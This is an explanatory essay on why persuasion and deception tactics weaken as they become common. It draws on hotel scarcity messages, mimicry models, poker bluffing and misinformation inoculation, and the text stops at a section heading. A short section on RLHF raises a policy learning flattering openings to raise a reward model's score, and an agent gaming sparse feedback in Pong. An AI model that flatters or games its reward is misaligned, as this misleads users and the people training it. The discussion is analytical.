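# Frequency-dependent effectiveness of persuasion and deception tactics

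## What it means for a tactic to weaken as it spreads

Some persuasion and deception tactics work well while few senders use them but become less effective as they spread. Biologists, who have described similar patterns in animals since the 1880s, call this negative frequency dependence. For example, hotel booking sites display "Only 2 rooms left" beside a room, and customers who fear losing it book sooner. In Behavioral Scientist's *Consumers Are Becoming Wise to Your Nudge*, a market researcher recalls interviewing Chris, a 52-year-old man, about a client's checkout page. Chris doubted that anyone expected him to believe the line, saying, "You see that everywhere."

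His remark implies that the line failed on him because so many sites had already used it, and that it might have worked if he had never seen it before. One interview cannot establish that, but the researcher took the idea seriously enough to compare the overuse of such messages to antibiotic resistance, in which each use of a drug helps the person who takes it but makes the drug slightly less effective for everyone else.

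### Potency as a function of prevalence

A *tactic* is a repeatable way of getting someone to believe, approve or do something, whether honest or deceptive. The *receiver* is the person or animal the sender aims it at. An *exploit* is a tactic that wins belief or approval through a weakness in the receiver's judgment rather than the merits of the case. Whether a message is an exploit depends on the facts as well as the wording. "Only 2 rooms left" is useful news if true but an exploit if thirty rooms remain.

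The *potency* of a tactic, written q, is the probability that it succeeds in one encounter. Its *prevalence*, written p, is the share of relevant encounters in which senders use it. For a study of hotel bookings, the relevant encounters are those on hotel sites, where a tactic can be routine even if it is rare in online shops generally. The central question is how potency changes with prevalence, which is given by the shape of the curve q(p).

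The curve may fall. Certain orchids offer no nectar and bear either yellow or purple flowers, and pollinators learn to associate a flower's colour with the missing reward. When experimenters changed the proportions of the two colours, each colour did worse the more common it was, as Christie and McNickle (2023) recount in *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*. The experiment concerned the plants' fitness, which sums up many visits, so it bears on potency only indirectly. The curve may also be flat, or it may rise. Warning colours are the standard example of a rising curve, because a predator remembers a common pattern better than a rare one, so a poisonous animal gains protection when many others look like it.

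In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) modelled the same deception twice, once with a constant success rate and once with a rate that falls as deceivers become more common. In their model, cheats hide their cheating from partners who try to cooperate only with cooperators, and q is the probability that a partner fails to recognise a deceiver. In the first version, q is constant. In the second, q equals 1 minus the share of deceivers in the population, so partners seldom detect deception when it is very rare and almost always detect it when it is the norm. They reasoned that cooperators would learn from experience to spot the trick. The straight-line relationship was the simplest choice and is not based on measurements.

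A tactic's *prevalence cost* is the potency it loses because it has itself become common. With everything else held equal, this is q(0) − q(p), where q(p) is the tactic's potency at prevalence p and q(0) is its potency when almost nobody uses it. For illustration, if q(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, the tactic succeeds 55 per cent of the time at a prevalence of 0.1 and 20 per cent of the time at a prevalence of 0.8. Since q(0) is 60 per cent, the prevalence cost at 0.8 is 40 percentage points.

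The same numbers show why a weakening tactic can keep spreading. Successes per hundred encounters, 100 × p × q(p), are 5.5 at a prevalence of 0.1, peak at 18 at 0.6 and fall to 16 at 0.8. At the peak, one more use still has a 30 per cent chance of success, which may be enough for the sender to try it. But that use also reduces the expected successes from all other uses by the same total amount. A small hotel site hardly changes p, so nearly all of that loss falls on other senders.

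### Four meanings of "common"

"Common" can refer to several quantities, and prevalence is only one of them. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) came close to measuring the prevalence of dark patterns, which are page designs that steer or deceive users into decisions they did not intend. Mathur and colleagues used software to examine 53,180 product pages on 11,286 shopping sites and found low-stock messages on 581 of the sites, about 5 per cent. This is a share of sites, not of encounters. Dark patterns were more likely to appear on popular sites, so the typical shopper probably met these messages more often than the 5 per cent suggests. Prevalence would change by itself if all shops doubled their low-stock messages, true and false alike, while a shopper visited half as many pages and no journalist noticed. She would see the same number of messages as before, and the same fraction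 of them would be false.

The share of low-stock messages that are false can change independently of how many are displayed. A shop that replaced its live stock count with a random number would raise the ratio of false to honest signals without displaying more messages. Mathur and colleagues counted low-stock messages whether or not they were true, and they found outright deception on only 183 of the 1,254 sites that used dark patterns of any kind, according to the University of Chicago's *The dirty tricks of online shopping, designed to make you spend more*. *Booking.com still misleading holidaymakers with 1 room left claims* (2019), by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes a London hotel where the site announced one last room while offering 34 others, ten of them almost identical and cheaper. Five of the ten such claims that Which? checked gave an inaccurate picture, according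 to *Booking.com accused of still using pressure selling tactics*.

Biologists often mean this ratio when they write about frequency. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, for example, states that mimicry works less well as mimics become more common relative to the animals they resemble. How many false signals receivers tolerate depends on how much each kind of mistake harms them. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of capuchin monkeys, argues that a high rate of false signals can persist where ignoring a true signal does great harm and responding to a false one does little. A monkey that ignores a real alarm may die, whereas one that flees a false alarm loses a mouthful of food. The harm to a customer who wrongly hurries to book a room falls between these two.

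"Common" can also describe how often one person has seen a tactic. An office worker who takes over her firm's travel bookings may see more scarcity claims in a month than in the previous five years, even though the sites haven't changed. The researchers in Behavioral Scientist had expected cynicism only in a subgroup, perhaps people who booked hotels regularly, and were surprised when 65 per cent of a representative British sample read the claims as sales pressure.

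Lastly, there is public knowledge of the tactic, which people can have without encountering it. When a newspaper explains how false stock counts work, its readers learn the trick, even though shops haven't changed what they display. As Mathur told a reporter about dark patterns, "Once you know about them, you see them everywhere." So in evidence like Chris's, a person's impression that a tactic has spread may only mean that they now notice it more.

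Real events tend to change several of these quantities at once. In February 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) announced that six booking sites had agreed to stop giving false impressions of a hotel's availability or popularity. It made no finding that they had broken the law. The announcement publicised the practice, and compliance would have reduced the share of messages that were false. Compliance need not have reduced prevalence, because the CMA's principles allowed truthful wording such as "Only X rooms left at this price on this site", according to SCL's *CMA publishes principles on accommodation booking websites*. A later drop in bookings per message would therefore have been hard to attribute to any one cause.

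### Other reasons a tactic may stop working

In biology, Brisson's *Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection Is Frequently Confounding* (2018) argues that many supposed examples of rarity being an advantage are something else, including influenza. A strain of flu declines after it has spread because the people it infected are now immune. Its prospects depend on how many people have already had it, not on its share of all infections, so they would be the same whether it were the only strain in circulation or one infection in a million.

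People's *recognition* of a tactic, their ability to identify it when someone uses it, may well work like immunity, depending on how many times they have encountered the tactic rather than on its share of the messages they see. A man who has seen the hotel line fifty times knows it, whether those fifty were all the sales messages he ever saw or a small part of them. On Brisson's strict usage, this kind of weakening would not count as negative frequency dependence. For human receivers, it seems more practical to use the term loosely and treat exposure and public knowledge as ways prevalence lowers potency. While the total number of encounters stays constant, share and count rise together, so the distinction between them matters only once the total grows.

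Brisson also separates rarity from novelty. If a large group of animals arrived at once with a defence new to the local parasites, the defence would work for all of them until the parasites adapted, even though it was common. Similarly, a trick that every shop adopted on the same morning would work well at first, despite a prevalence of 1. The curve q(p) is therefore best read as a tactic's potency after receivers have had time to adjust.

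A tactic that weakens as it spreads becomes less effective for everyone who uses it. Someone who has grown suspicious of scarcity claims will resist a newly worded one, even on a site he has never visited, and he may be giving it close attention. This effect is easily confused with boredom, which is a response to a particular message. A customer who has seen one advertisement thirty times stops attending to it, but people who haven't seen it are unaffected, and a fresh version may win the customer back.

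A belief that fades after the encounter is also different from a tactic that weakens. Suppose a traveller books in a hurry because she thinks a hotel is nearly full, and a week later no longer thinks it was. The tactic still worked, because she believed the claim when she booked. Potency concerns success in the encounter, so q does not change when the belief fades later. Researchers who measure opinions only once, weeks after a message, cannot tell whether the tactic failed or worked and then wore off.

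A tactic can also weaken because circumstances change, not because it has spread. When hotels are half empty, travellers have good reason to ignore "Only 2 rooms left", even if fewer sites use the line than before. Researchers can separate these causes by deliberately varying how common the tactic is. Christie and McNickle recommend experiments that set the relative abundance of two types directly and repeat the comparison at several total densities, and Brisson suggests reintroducing a variant that was once common and has since died out. A comparable test on people would place similar groups in settings where senders use a tactic in different shares of encounters, say a tenth or four fifths, while keeping the ratio of true to false messages constant. It would then try the tactic on everyone in wording that nobody has seen.

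### Training on human approval

A comparable question arises about AI systems, because companies train them on people's approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The first is to produce a language model that can follow instructions. Next, *raters*, people whom a company pays or asks to judge the model's outputs, see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Engineers use many of these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer.

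The Bradley–Terry formula is commonly used to predict choices from scores. If R(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ is 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when y₀ scores one point higher.

The last step changes the language model itself, which engineers call the *policy* and treat as a probability distribution over possible responses. The policy generates answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) defines the penalty on an answer as β times the logarithm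 of the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the starting model, where β is a number the engineers choose. The penalty for an answer that has become ten times as probable is 2.3β.

This last step can run without raters. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the recipe standard, Lambert gives about 33,000 prompts for training the reward model and 31,000 for optimising the policy against it. The reward model is a *fixed evaluator*, meaning that the way it responds does not change during that optimisation.

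Engineers can instead collect preferences during training, which is called online RLHF, rather than rely on a dataset collected beforehand, as in offline RLHF. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes both. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gave early evidence that the choice matters. When human feedback was collected only at the beginning, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which produced extremely long rallies. In *iterated RLHF*, engineers repeat the whole cycle with new preference data and a retrained reward model each time, though the evaluator may still be fixed within a round. Lambert notes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training.

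Chris's suspicion came from his history with the hotel line, whereas a reward model receives only one prompt and one answer at a time. Suppose a flattering opening raises the score, and training pushes the policy to begin nearly every answer with one. Does anything in training then make flattery less effective, and could the penalty for drifting from the starting model do this? Or does flattery lose its effect only after release, when millions of people start seeing the same opening every day?

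## Models in which deception pays only while it is rare

Overuse weakens a tactic only if receivers have a reason to respond differently and some way of finding out that they should. Biologists and game theorists have built several models of how this happens, and the oldest idea among them is Batesian mimicry. In 1862 the English naturalist Henry Walter Bates described harmless Amazonian butterflies that looked almost exactly like foul-tasting ones, and he argued that the resemblance kept birds away.

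### Mimicry and the predator's stakes

A Batesian *mimic* is a harmless animal with the warning pattern of a defended one, which may be poisonous, bitter or able to sting. The deception succeeds when a predator sees the pattern and leaves the mimic alone. Only encounters with animals that have the pattern count, so the prevalence p is the share of these animals that are mimics.

Suppose a predator cannot tell mimics from defended animals, and a fraction p of the animals it meets are mimics. It gains B by eating a mimic and loses C by attacking a defended animal. An attack therefore yields pB − (1 − p)C on average, while moving on yields nothing. The predator should avoid the shared pattern when (1 − p)C > pB, or equivalently when p < C/(B + C).

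The share of mimics at which the deception stops working depends on how much a sting harms a predator relative to how much a meal benefits it. Suppose that in one forest the harm is nine times the benefit (C = 9, B = 1). Predators there should avoid the pattern until mimics make up 90 per cent of the animals that have it. In a second forest, where the harm and benefit are equal (C = B = 1), the limit is 50 per cent. If mimics make up 80 per cent in both, an attack loses 1 unit on average in the first forest and gains 0.6 in the second.

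If a predator knows p and acts on it, the potency q(p) stays at 1 up to the limit and drops to 0 beyond it. An ecologist might compare a site with 10 per cent mimics to one with 60 per cent, where stings are severe enough to keep both below the limit. The ecologist would find mimicry equally effective at both sites and might wrongly conclude that it works however common mimics become. Beyond the limit, predators attack the defended animals too, so the pattern also stops working as an honest warning.

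Real predators have to learn the proportion of mimics, p, from experience, so the benefit of mimicry probably declines gradually as p rises instead of disappearing suddenly at a threshold. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* describes a classic experiment in which Brower offered starlings ordinary mealworms, which served as the mimics, and mealworms that tasted of bitter quinine. Nearly all the mimics survived when they were few, and their survival rate fell as their share rose.

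Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, used a mathematical model of choice under uncertainty to study how good an imitation has to be. He found that natural selection does little to improve a mimic's likeness beyond a certain point if attacking the defended species does the predator serious harm, or if the mimic is rare or hardly worth catching.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested how punishment for a wrong attack affected the choices of 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln. Each participant saw 30 rectangles of blue and yellow pixels, one at a time, and chose whether to attack each one. Every pixel in a "defended" rectangle had an even chance of being blue, while mimics ranged from that mixture to mostly blue or mostly yellow. Attacking a mimic earned a point. Attacking a defended rectangle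 lost a point and set off a wristband, which gave some participants a mild electric shock and others only a vibration.

People who risked the shock left cruder mimics alone and hesitated longer before attacking a rectangle that closely resembled a defended one. Participants avoided the defended rectangles 93 per cent of the time overall, and the shock made no clear difference to this rate. The results support the idea that a higher C protects cruder mimics. But Pike and Burman did not vary the share of mimics, so they did not test the predicted limit on p.

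The inequality covers only two choices, but a bird can also take a small bite and leave the rest. Suppose that tasting reduces the predator's gain by k and always reveals whether the animal is a mimic. A predator that tastes every animal with the pattern then gains pB − k on average. In the forest with the severe stings, an illustrative k of 0.2 makes tasting better than moving on once mimics exceed 20 per cent, far below the previous limit of 90 per cent. Severe stings therefore help mimics only if k is large or tasting is unreliable.

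Wild birds seem to check prey more often when its colour is a poor guide to its taste. He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues (2022), in *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability*, put out 4,800 mealworms in six parks in Nanning, China, and six in Kyoto, Japan. They injected some worms with quinine and others, the mimics, with water, and marked both kinds with the same colour. In each city the share of mimics ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. Birds most often bit a worm and left part of it when the share was 40 or 60 per cent, where colour was least informative about taste.

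However, He and colleagues tried each share in only one park per city, so differences between parks could explain some of the pattern. In Kyoto, birds also tasted and rejected harmless control worms at different rates in different parks. When the team counted rejections as a fraction of attacks, only Kyoto showed the expected peak at intermediate shares. In Nanning, the fraction was highest where there were no mimics and lowest where there were no defended worms.

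Predators may also have other food available. If it would bring a gain of A in the time an attack takes, attacking is worthwhile only when pB − (1 − p)C is greater than A, and the limit on p, the share of mimics, rises to (A + C)/(B + C). With C = B = 1 and an illustrative A of 0.5, the limit rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If A is as large as B, attacking is not worthwhile at any share of mimics.

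Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, simulated predators that learned from each meal, gradually forgot, and attacked only when they expected the prey to be at least as good as the alternatives. When other food was plentiful, adding mimics did not increase the danger to the defended species. The risk to both mimics and defended animals depended on the absolute number of defended animals, not on their ratio to mimics, presumably because forgetful predators need reminders. Mimics in two forests with the same ratio could therefore face very different risks if one forest held ten times as many animals of both kinds.

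### Rare forms that predators overlook

A harmless animal can also benefit from rarity without resembling anything dangerous. Birds that hunt for well-hidden insects learn what the common kind looks like and search for that, so they miss unusual ones. Biologists call this *apostatic selection*. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* gives the example of adders, which may be patterned or black. Crows probably kill more of whichever form is more common, which helps both forms persist.

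Apostatic selection depends on how common a form is among all the forms of the prey, rather than on its ratio to some defended animal. What the predator stands to gain or lose also matters less, because the predator fails to notice the rare form rather than deciding to spare it.

The two processes can be hard to tell apart. In many damselfly species, some females are coloured like males, which may spare them long and dangerous matings. If males mistake these females for other males, the colour should work better when real males are plentiful. If males instead learn to look for the most common kind of female, the number of males doesn't matter, and any uncommon colour would help.

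Human deception has plausible counterparts to both. A false invoice is like a mimic in that it works because the victim's firm receives and pays genuine ones. If genuine invoices stopped arriving by post, staff would soon have reason to distrust any posted invoice. A scam unlike any people have been warned about needs no genuine counterpart, and it loses its advantage once people know what to look for. If attention then moves to newer scams, the old one may work again.

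### Cooperators, deceivers and open cheats

Mimics and predators are usually different species, but McNally and Jackson modelled deception within a single population. Any individual can help its partner, in which case the helper loses c and the partner gains b. They compared three strategies, whose shares of the population are written here as y, x and z.

| Strategy | Share | Behaviour | Average payoff per round |
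|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | y | Tries to help only other cooperators | (b − c)y − chx − csz |
| Tactical deceiver | x | Never helps, and pays d to hide it | bhy − d |
| Honest defector | z | Never helps, and does not hide it | bsy |

Cooperators help honest defectors by mistake in a share s of their interactions. They fail to recognise a deceiver with probability q, and when they do recognise one, they still help it by mistake with probability s. They therefore help deceivers in a share h = q + s − qs of interactions. A strategy spreads when its payoff is above the population's average and declines when it is below.

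McNally and Jackson used b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 in their examples. The example here uses the same values and adds an illustrative d of 0.2. First suppose that q is always 0.8, so h is 0.84. In a population of cooperators, everyone earns b − c = 1. A single deceiver among them earns 1.5 × 0.84 − 0.2 = 1.06, so deceivers start to spread. While there are no honest defectors, deceivers earn 0.06 + 0.16x more than cooperators. This lead grows as deceivers become more common, because cooperators waste more help on them.

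Deceivers therefore displace all the cooperators. Each deceiver then earns −0.2, because hiding its cheating still lowers its payoff and no cooperators are left to fool. An honest defector earns 0, so honest defectors replace the deceivers. Cooperators cannot return, because a lone cooperator among honest defectors loses cs = 0.1 per round by helping them by mistake. If q had been 0.5, the first deceiver would have earned only 0.7 and deception would have died out. With a constant q, deception either fails to spread or destroys the cooperation it depends on.

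Now let q fall as deceivers spread, with q = 1 − x, so that h is 1 − 0.8x. While there are no honest defectors, y is 1 − x, and the payoffs are:

- Deceiver: 1.5(1 − 0.8x)(1 − x) − 0.2 = 1.3 − 2.7x + 1.2x²
- Cooperator: (1 − x) − 0.5(1 − 0.8x)x = 1 − 1.5x + 0.4x²

The deceivers' payoff exceeds the cooperators' by 0.3 − 1.2x + 0.8x², where x is the deceivers' share of the population. This difference is zero when x is about 32 per cent. Deceivers increase below that share and decline above it, so the population settles there. Honest defectors cannot invade, because they would earn about 0.2 per round while everyone else earns 0.56. Even the deceivers earn less than the 1 per round they would get if everyone cooperated.

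The stable share of deceivers depends strongly on d, the cost of deceiving. With the other numbers unchanged, the share is 50 per cent if d is 0.1, 19 per cent if it is 0.3 and 9 per cent if it is 0.4. Because d is the same for each deceiver however many others there are, it is not itself a prevalence cost. Without the fall in q, no value of d would produce a stable mixture.

Cooperators can also invade a population of deceivers if d is greater than cs. When everyone else is a deceiver, q is 0, so a lone cooperator earns −cs and the deceivers earn −d. In this example d is 0.2 and cs is 0.1, so cooperators can invade. McNally and Jackson print the condition as −cs < −d, which appears to be reversed because it contradicts their payoffs.

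The stable mixture also depends on how steeply q falls. If cooperators' recognition improves only half as fast, so that q = 1 − x/2, the deceivers' lead becomes 0.3 − 0.6x + 0.4x², which is positive for every x. Deceivers displace the cooperators and honest defectors then take over, as they did when q was constant. If q falls linearly from 1, a lasting mixture requires it to fall by more than two-thirds by the time everyone is a deceiver. Evidence that a tactic weakens as it spreads therefore does not by itself show that it will remain uncommon.

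McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species and found more reports of deception in those that cooperated more by forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. This fits their argument that cooperation creates opportunities for deceivers, but it does not show whether deception succeeds less often where it is common. They caution that nearly all the reports were anecdotes.

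### How often to bluff in poker

A poker player can decide how often to deceive. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one player bets another 100 in the last round. The bettor has either a certain winner or a worthless hand. The opponent can fold and lose nothing more, or pay 100 chips to call. Calling wins 200 chips (the original pot plus the bet) if the bet is a bluff and loses 100 if it is not.

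If f is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling gains 200f − 100(1 − f) chips on average. This is zero when f is one third, which is the equilibrium share. If the bettor bluffs more often than that, the opponent should call every time. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent should always fold, and the bettor could profit by bluffing more.

The calculation is the same as for the predator, with calling in place of attacking. B is 200 and C is 100, so C/(B + C) is one third. Smaller bets support a lower proportion of bluffs, because calling costs less relative to what it can win. If the bet is half the pot, one bet in four should be a bluff.

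The opponent also has to mix responses. A bluff wins the 100 chips in the pot if the opponent folds and loses the 100-chip bet if the opponent calls. The opponent should therefore call half the time, so that the bettor gains nothing by bluffing more or less often. At equilibrium, the potency of a bluff is 50 per cent.

A player who bluffs too much against the same opponent bears the whole loss, whereas a small hotel site that overuses scarcity messages mostly hurts its rivals. The player therefore has a reason to limit bluffing, but only if the opponent adjusts. If the opponent folds 60 per cent of the time however often the player bluffs, a pot-sized bluff into a pot of 100 chips gains 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips on average, so the best plan is to bluff with every worthless hand.

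### Whether the mixture lasts

Even if a mixture of honesty and deception would be stable, a population may never reach it. Biologists have disagreed about whether a population would reach such a mixture in its threat displays. In a game that Enquist introduced, two animals compete for something valuable, and each knows its own strength but not the other's. They exchange signals, which do not in themselves reduce an animal's fitness. Each then flees, attacks, or waits and attacks only if the other stays. A weak animal bluffs by giving the signal that strong animals use.

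*When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) describes conflicting results from simulations of this game. Számadó and Szalai started with eight strategies, tried more than 10,000 combinations of costs and benefits, and found several stable mixtures that included bluffers. Hamblin and Hurd allowed all 324 possible strategies but tried only 12 combinations, and neither honest nor deceptive signalling evolved. Helgesen and colleagues also found no mixture with bluffing, and claimed that nobody had a working model of such a system.

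Számadó then ran new simulations in which any strategy could evolve, using both his own payoffs and those of his critics. Both honest signalling and partial bluffing evolved readily. The outcome depended mainly on the range of costs and benefits and on the starting strategies. Signalling of either kind was more likely to evolve when the population began with a few strategies than with a random mixture. However, he was defending his own earlier study, and he retested only those of its cost and benefit ranges in which signalling had already evolved. His results show that partial bluffing can evolve, but not how often it does so in nature.

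In other models, the population circles the balance point without settling. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) models senders who see the result of a coin toss and report it truthfully or falsely to receivers, who believe or disbelieve the report. The sender wins if the receiver gets the wrong answer, and players copy others in the same role who have done better. Liars increase whenever more than half of the receivers are believers, and believers decline whenever more than half of the senders are liars. In a very large population, the share of senders who lie and the share of receivers who believe both circle around one half forever.

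A lie's chance of success in this model therefore depends on the recent past as well as on how common lying is now. Suppose both sides have equal stakes, and 60 per cent of senders start as liars and 60 per cent of receivers as believers. According to the model's equations, when liars make up exactly half of the senders, a lie succeeds 64 per cent of the time if lying is rising but only 36 per cent if it is falling. A survey taken at either moment would misrepresent q(p).

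In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies on each side. Vieira and Fontanari found that the side with more at stake, meaning a larger difference between its payoffs for success and failure, is then more likely to lose. Players with more at stake copy successful peers more readily, so their side tends to become uniform first. The slower side can then adopt whichever strategy beats the one the first side has settled on. If swindlers depend on their lies for a living while each target risks only a few pounds, the model favours the targets.

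This result depends on the assumption that a strategy never returns once it has disappeared. In these simulations, a population of only truth-tellers and believers would stay that way forever, even though anyone who lied would be certain to succeed.

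## Why people discount common tricks and miss rare ones

The models of mimicry, cheating and bluffing mostly assume that receivers respond when deception spreads. People may do so in three ways. They can learn to recognise the tactic. They can come to expect most messages of a certain kind to be false, even if they cannot tell which ones are. They can also rely on defences that other people maintain, such as newspaper warnings and email filters.

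Each route depends on a different meaning of "common". Recognition grows with the number of times someone has encountered the tactic, expectations depend on the proportion of such messages that are false, and shared defences usually develop after the tactic becomes publicly known. A tactic can therefore become less effective through one route alone. For example, a bank customer who has never had a call from a fake fraud department may hang up on the first one because her bank has warned her.

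### Recognising a tactic

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about the goals and tactics of those who try to persuade them, and use this knowledge to respond. They call it a "change of meaning" when someone begins to see an action as a tactic. Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her. She takes this as his opinion until she hears him say the same to the next three people. After that, she hears the remark as an attempt to make a sale and learns little from it about the coat.

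People can recognise a tactic without knowing whether the message is true. A shopper may spot a sales tactic, but the coat may still suit her. Recognising a tactic can also hurt honest senders as much as dishonest ones. Chris dismissed "Only 2 rooms left" because he saw it everywhere, but he couldn't tell from the line which hotels were nearly full.

### How a true notice loses its value

A message can also lose its value without anyone learning to recognise the trick. Suppose one hotel in five is nearly full and posts a notice saying so, and a share f of the other hotels fake the same notice. Of 100 hotels, 20 display it honestly and 80f display it falsely, so the probability that a notice is true is 20/(20 + 80f).

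| Share of other hotels that fake the notice (f) | Hotels that display it | Probability that a notice is true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 83% |
| 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

Suppose a traveller who has seen no notice would put the chance that a hotel is nearly full at 20 per cent. If every hotel displays the notice, her estimate stays at 20 per cent because she learns nothing from seeing it. Honest hotels lose as much as the others, because their notices look the same. Like a predator facing mimics, she tolerates only so many false signals. If she hurries only when a notice is more likely true than false, it stops working on her once f exceeds 25 per cent. Other travellers will have different limits, so the notice's potency across all of them would decline gradually.

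To respond in this way, the traveller needs some idea of f, which the notices themselves do not provide. She might get it by arriving at a "nearly full" hotel and finding the corridors empty. According to the communication researcher Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, most lies outside the laboratory come to light afterwards through a confession or other evidence. Hotel guests rarely learn how many rooms were free when they booked, so their estimate of f may lag far behind the true value. If nobody can check a false claim later, people may go a long time without learning from experience to discount it.

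### Defences that other people maintain

A shared defence lets one person's discovery of a tactic protect people who have never met it. When an employee reports a fraudulent email, the company can remove copies from everyone else's inbox. The tactic then fails even against colleagues who would have believed the email, and they may never know it was sent.

Defences such as filters and news warnings probably depend on prevalence too, because somebody has to decide that a tactic is worth defending against. A filter's operators learn about a scam from complaints, and a newspaper wants a story that concerns many readers. A trick that reaches forty people a year may produce too few complaints for anyone to see a pattern. However, a vague public warning may simply teach people to trust everything less.

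### Wariness and discernment

*Wariness* means trusting all messages less, while *discernment* means telling honest messages from deceptive ones more accurately. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, explain how it applies to news. Each item gives a reader some impression of how true it seems, and the reader believes it if that impression reaches a cut-off. True items seem truer on average, but some false items seem truer than some true ones.

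The measure of discernment is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Raising the cut-off makes a reader warier without changing d′. The table uses chosen numbers and assumes that both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution, with an average of 0 for false messages.

| Receiver | d′ | Cut-off | True messages believed | False messages believed |
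|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Wary | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Discerning | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The last column shows the potency of a false message. Wariness and discernment reduce it equally here, so researchers could not distinguish the two in an experiment that showed people only false messages. When half the messages are true, the trusting and wary receivers are each right 67 per cent of the time, and the discerning receiver is right 84 per cent of the time.

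Wariness can still be a sensible response to widespread deception. If d′ is 1 and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, mistakes are fewest when the cut-off is 0.5 plus the natural logarithm of the ratio of false to true messages. When one message in five is false, a receiver who uses this cut-off believes 97 per cent of true messages and 81 per cent of false ones. When four in five are false, she believes 19 per cent of true messages and 3 per cent of false ones. Lies are much less effective in the second case, although she is no better at spotting them. This extends the hotel example to receivers who have a little evidence about each message.

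### What warnings do

Telling people they might be deceived seems mostly to make them warier. Levine and McCornack found in 1990 that a forewarning weakened people's tendency to believe others but did not remove it, as Levine recounts in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021). Later work showed that suspicion makes people better at judging lies but worse at judging truths, and that the gains and losses cancel out.

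Stel and colleagues reported in 2020 that distrustful participants judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. They suggested that distrust makes people rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this, because signs such as averted eyes are generally useless rather than misleading, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance but not far below it. He suspects that the few speakers in the study were unusual.

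Similarly, a general warning to social media readers reduced their belief in true headlines as well as false ones (Clayton et al., 2020, as described by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham).

More specific lessons might work better. The online games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* expose players to common misinformation techniques in the hope that they will resist them later. Psychologists call this *inoculation*, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened virus. The games are meant to teach people to recognize a tactic without waiting for it to become common.

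Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of the two games. They compared how many true and false items people accepted across a range of cut-offs, which let them measure discernment separately from wariness. When the true and false items were comparable, players rated more items of both kinds as false, but the games did not improve their discernment.

Two larger analyses then reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments (37,025 participants) and found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments (30,530 participants) and found that inoculation and media literacy training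 made people more sceptical overall but no more discerning.

Both analyses used signal detection theory, so that choice does not explain their disagreement. The second covered a wider range of interventions, including one in which people wrote letters to their elders, but its negative conclusion also applied to inoculation. Van der Linden, one of Simchon's co-authors, had also set out with other researchers to develop inoculation as a "broad-spectrum vaccine", so independent confirmation would be useful. It therefore remains uncertain whether such lessons improve discernment.

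The second analysis also found that paying people improved their discernment without making them stricter. Payment does not teach anyone to recognise a false headline, so some participants probably had more ability than they normally used. If so, a tactic that people could detect if they tried may keep working as long as checking does not seem worth the effort.

Warnings seem even less helpful against *deepfakes*, which are recordings that AI has fabricated or altered. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) told some participants about telltale faults such as irregular shadows and speech glitches, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. Across the study, participants averaged 66 per cent accuracy and 78 per cent confidence, and those who were warned seemed more confident than the rest. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that warnings may lead people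 to call more authentic clips fake without helping them spot fabricated ones.

This kind of wariness can help wrongdoers. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that the video is a deepfake, and listeners who have heard many warnings about deepfakes have more reason to think he might be right. Commentators call this advantage the *liar's dividend*. In the illustrative table, the wary receiver believes 50 per cent of true messages, compared with 84 per cent for the trusting one, and the politician benefits from that difference.

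The warning experiments support only part of this argument, because they measured whether people thought a clip was genuine, not whether they forgave a politician who denied it. Denying that a clip is genuine is also a tactic, which should work better as deepfakes become better known but might work less well if every guilty person used it.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

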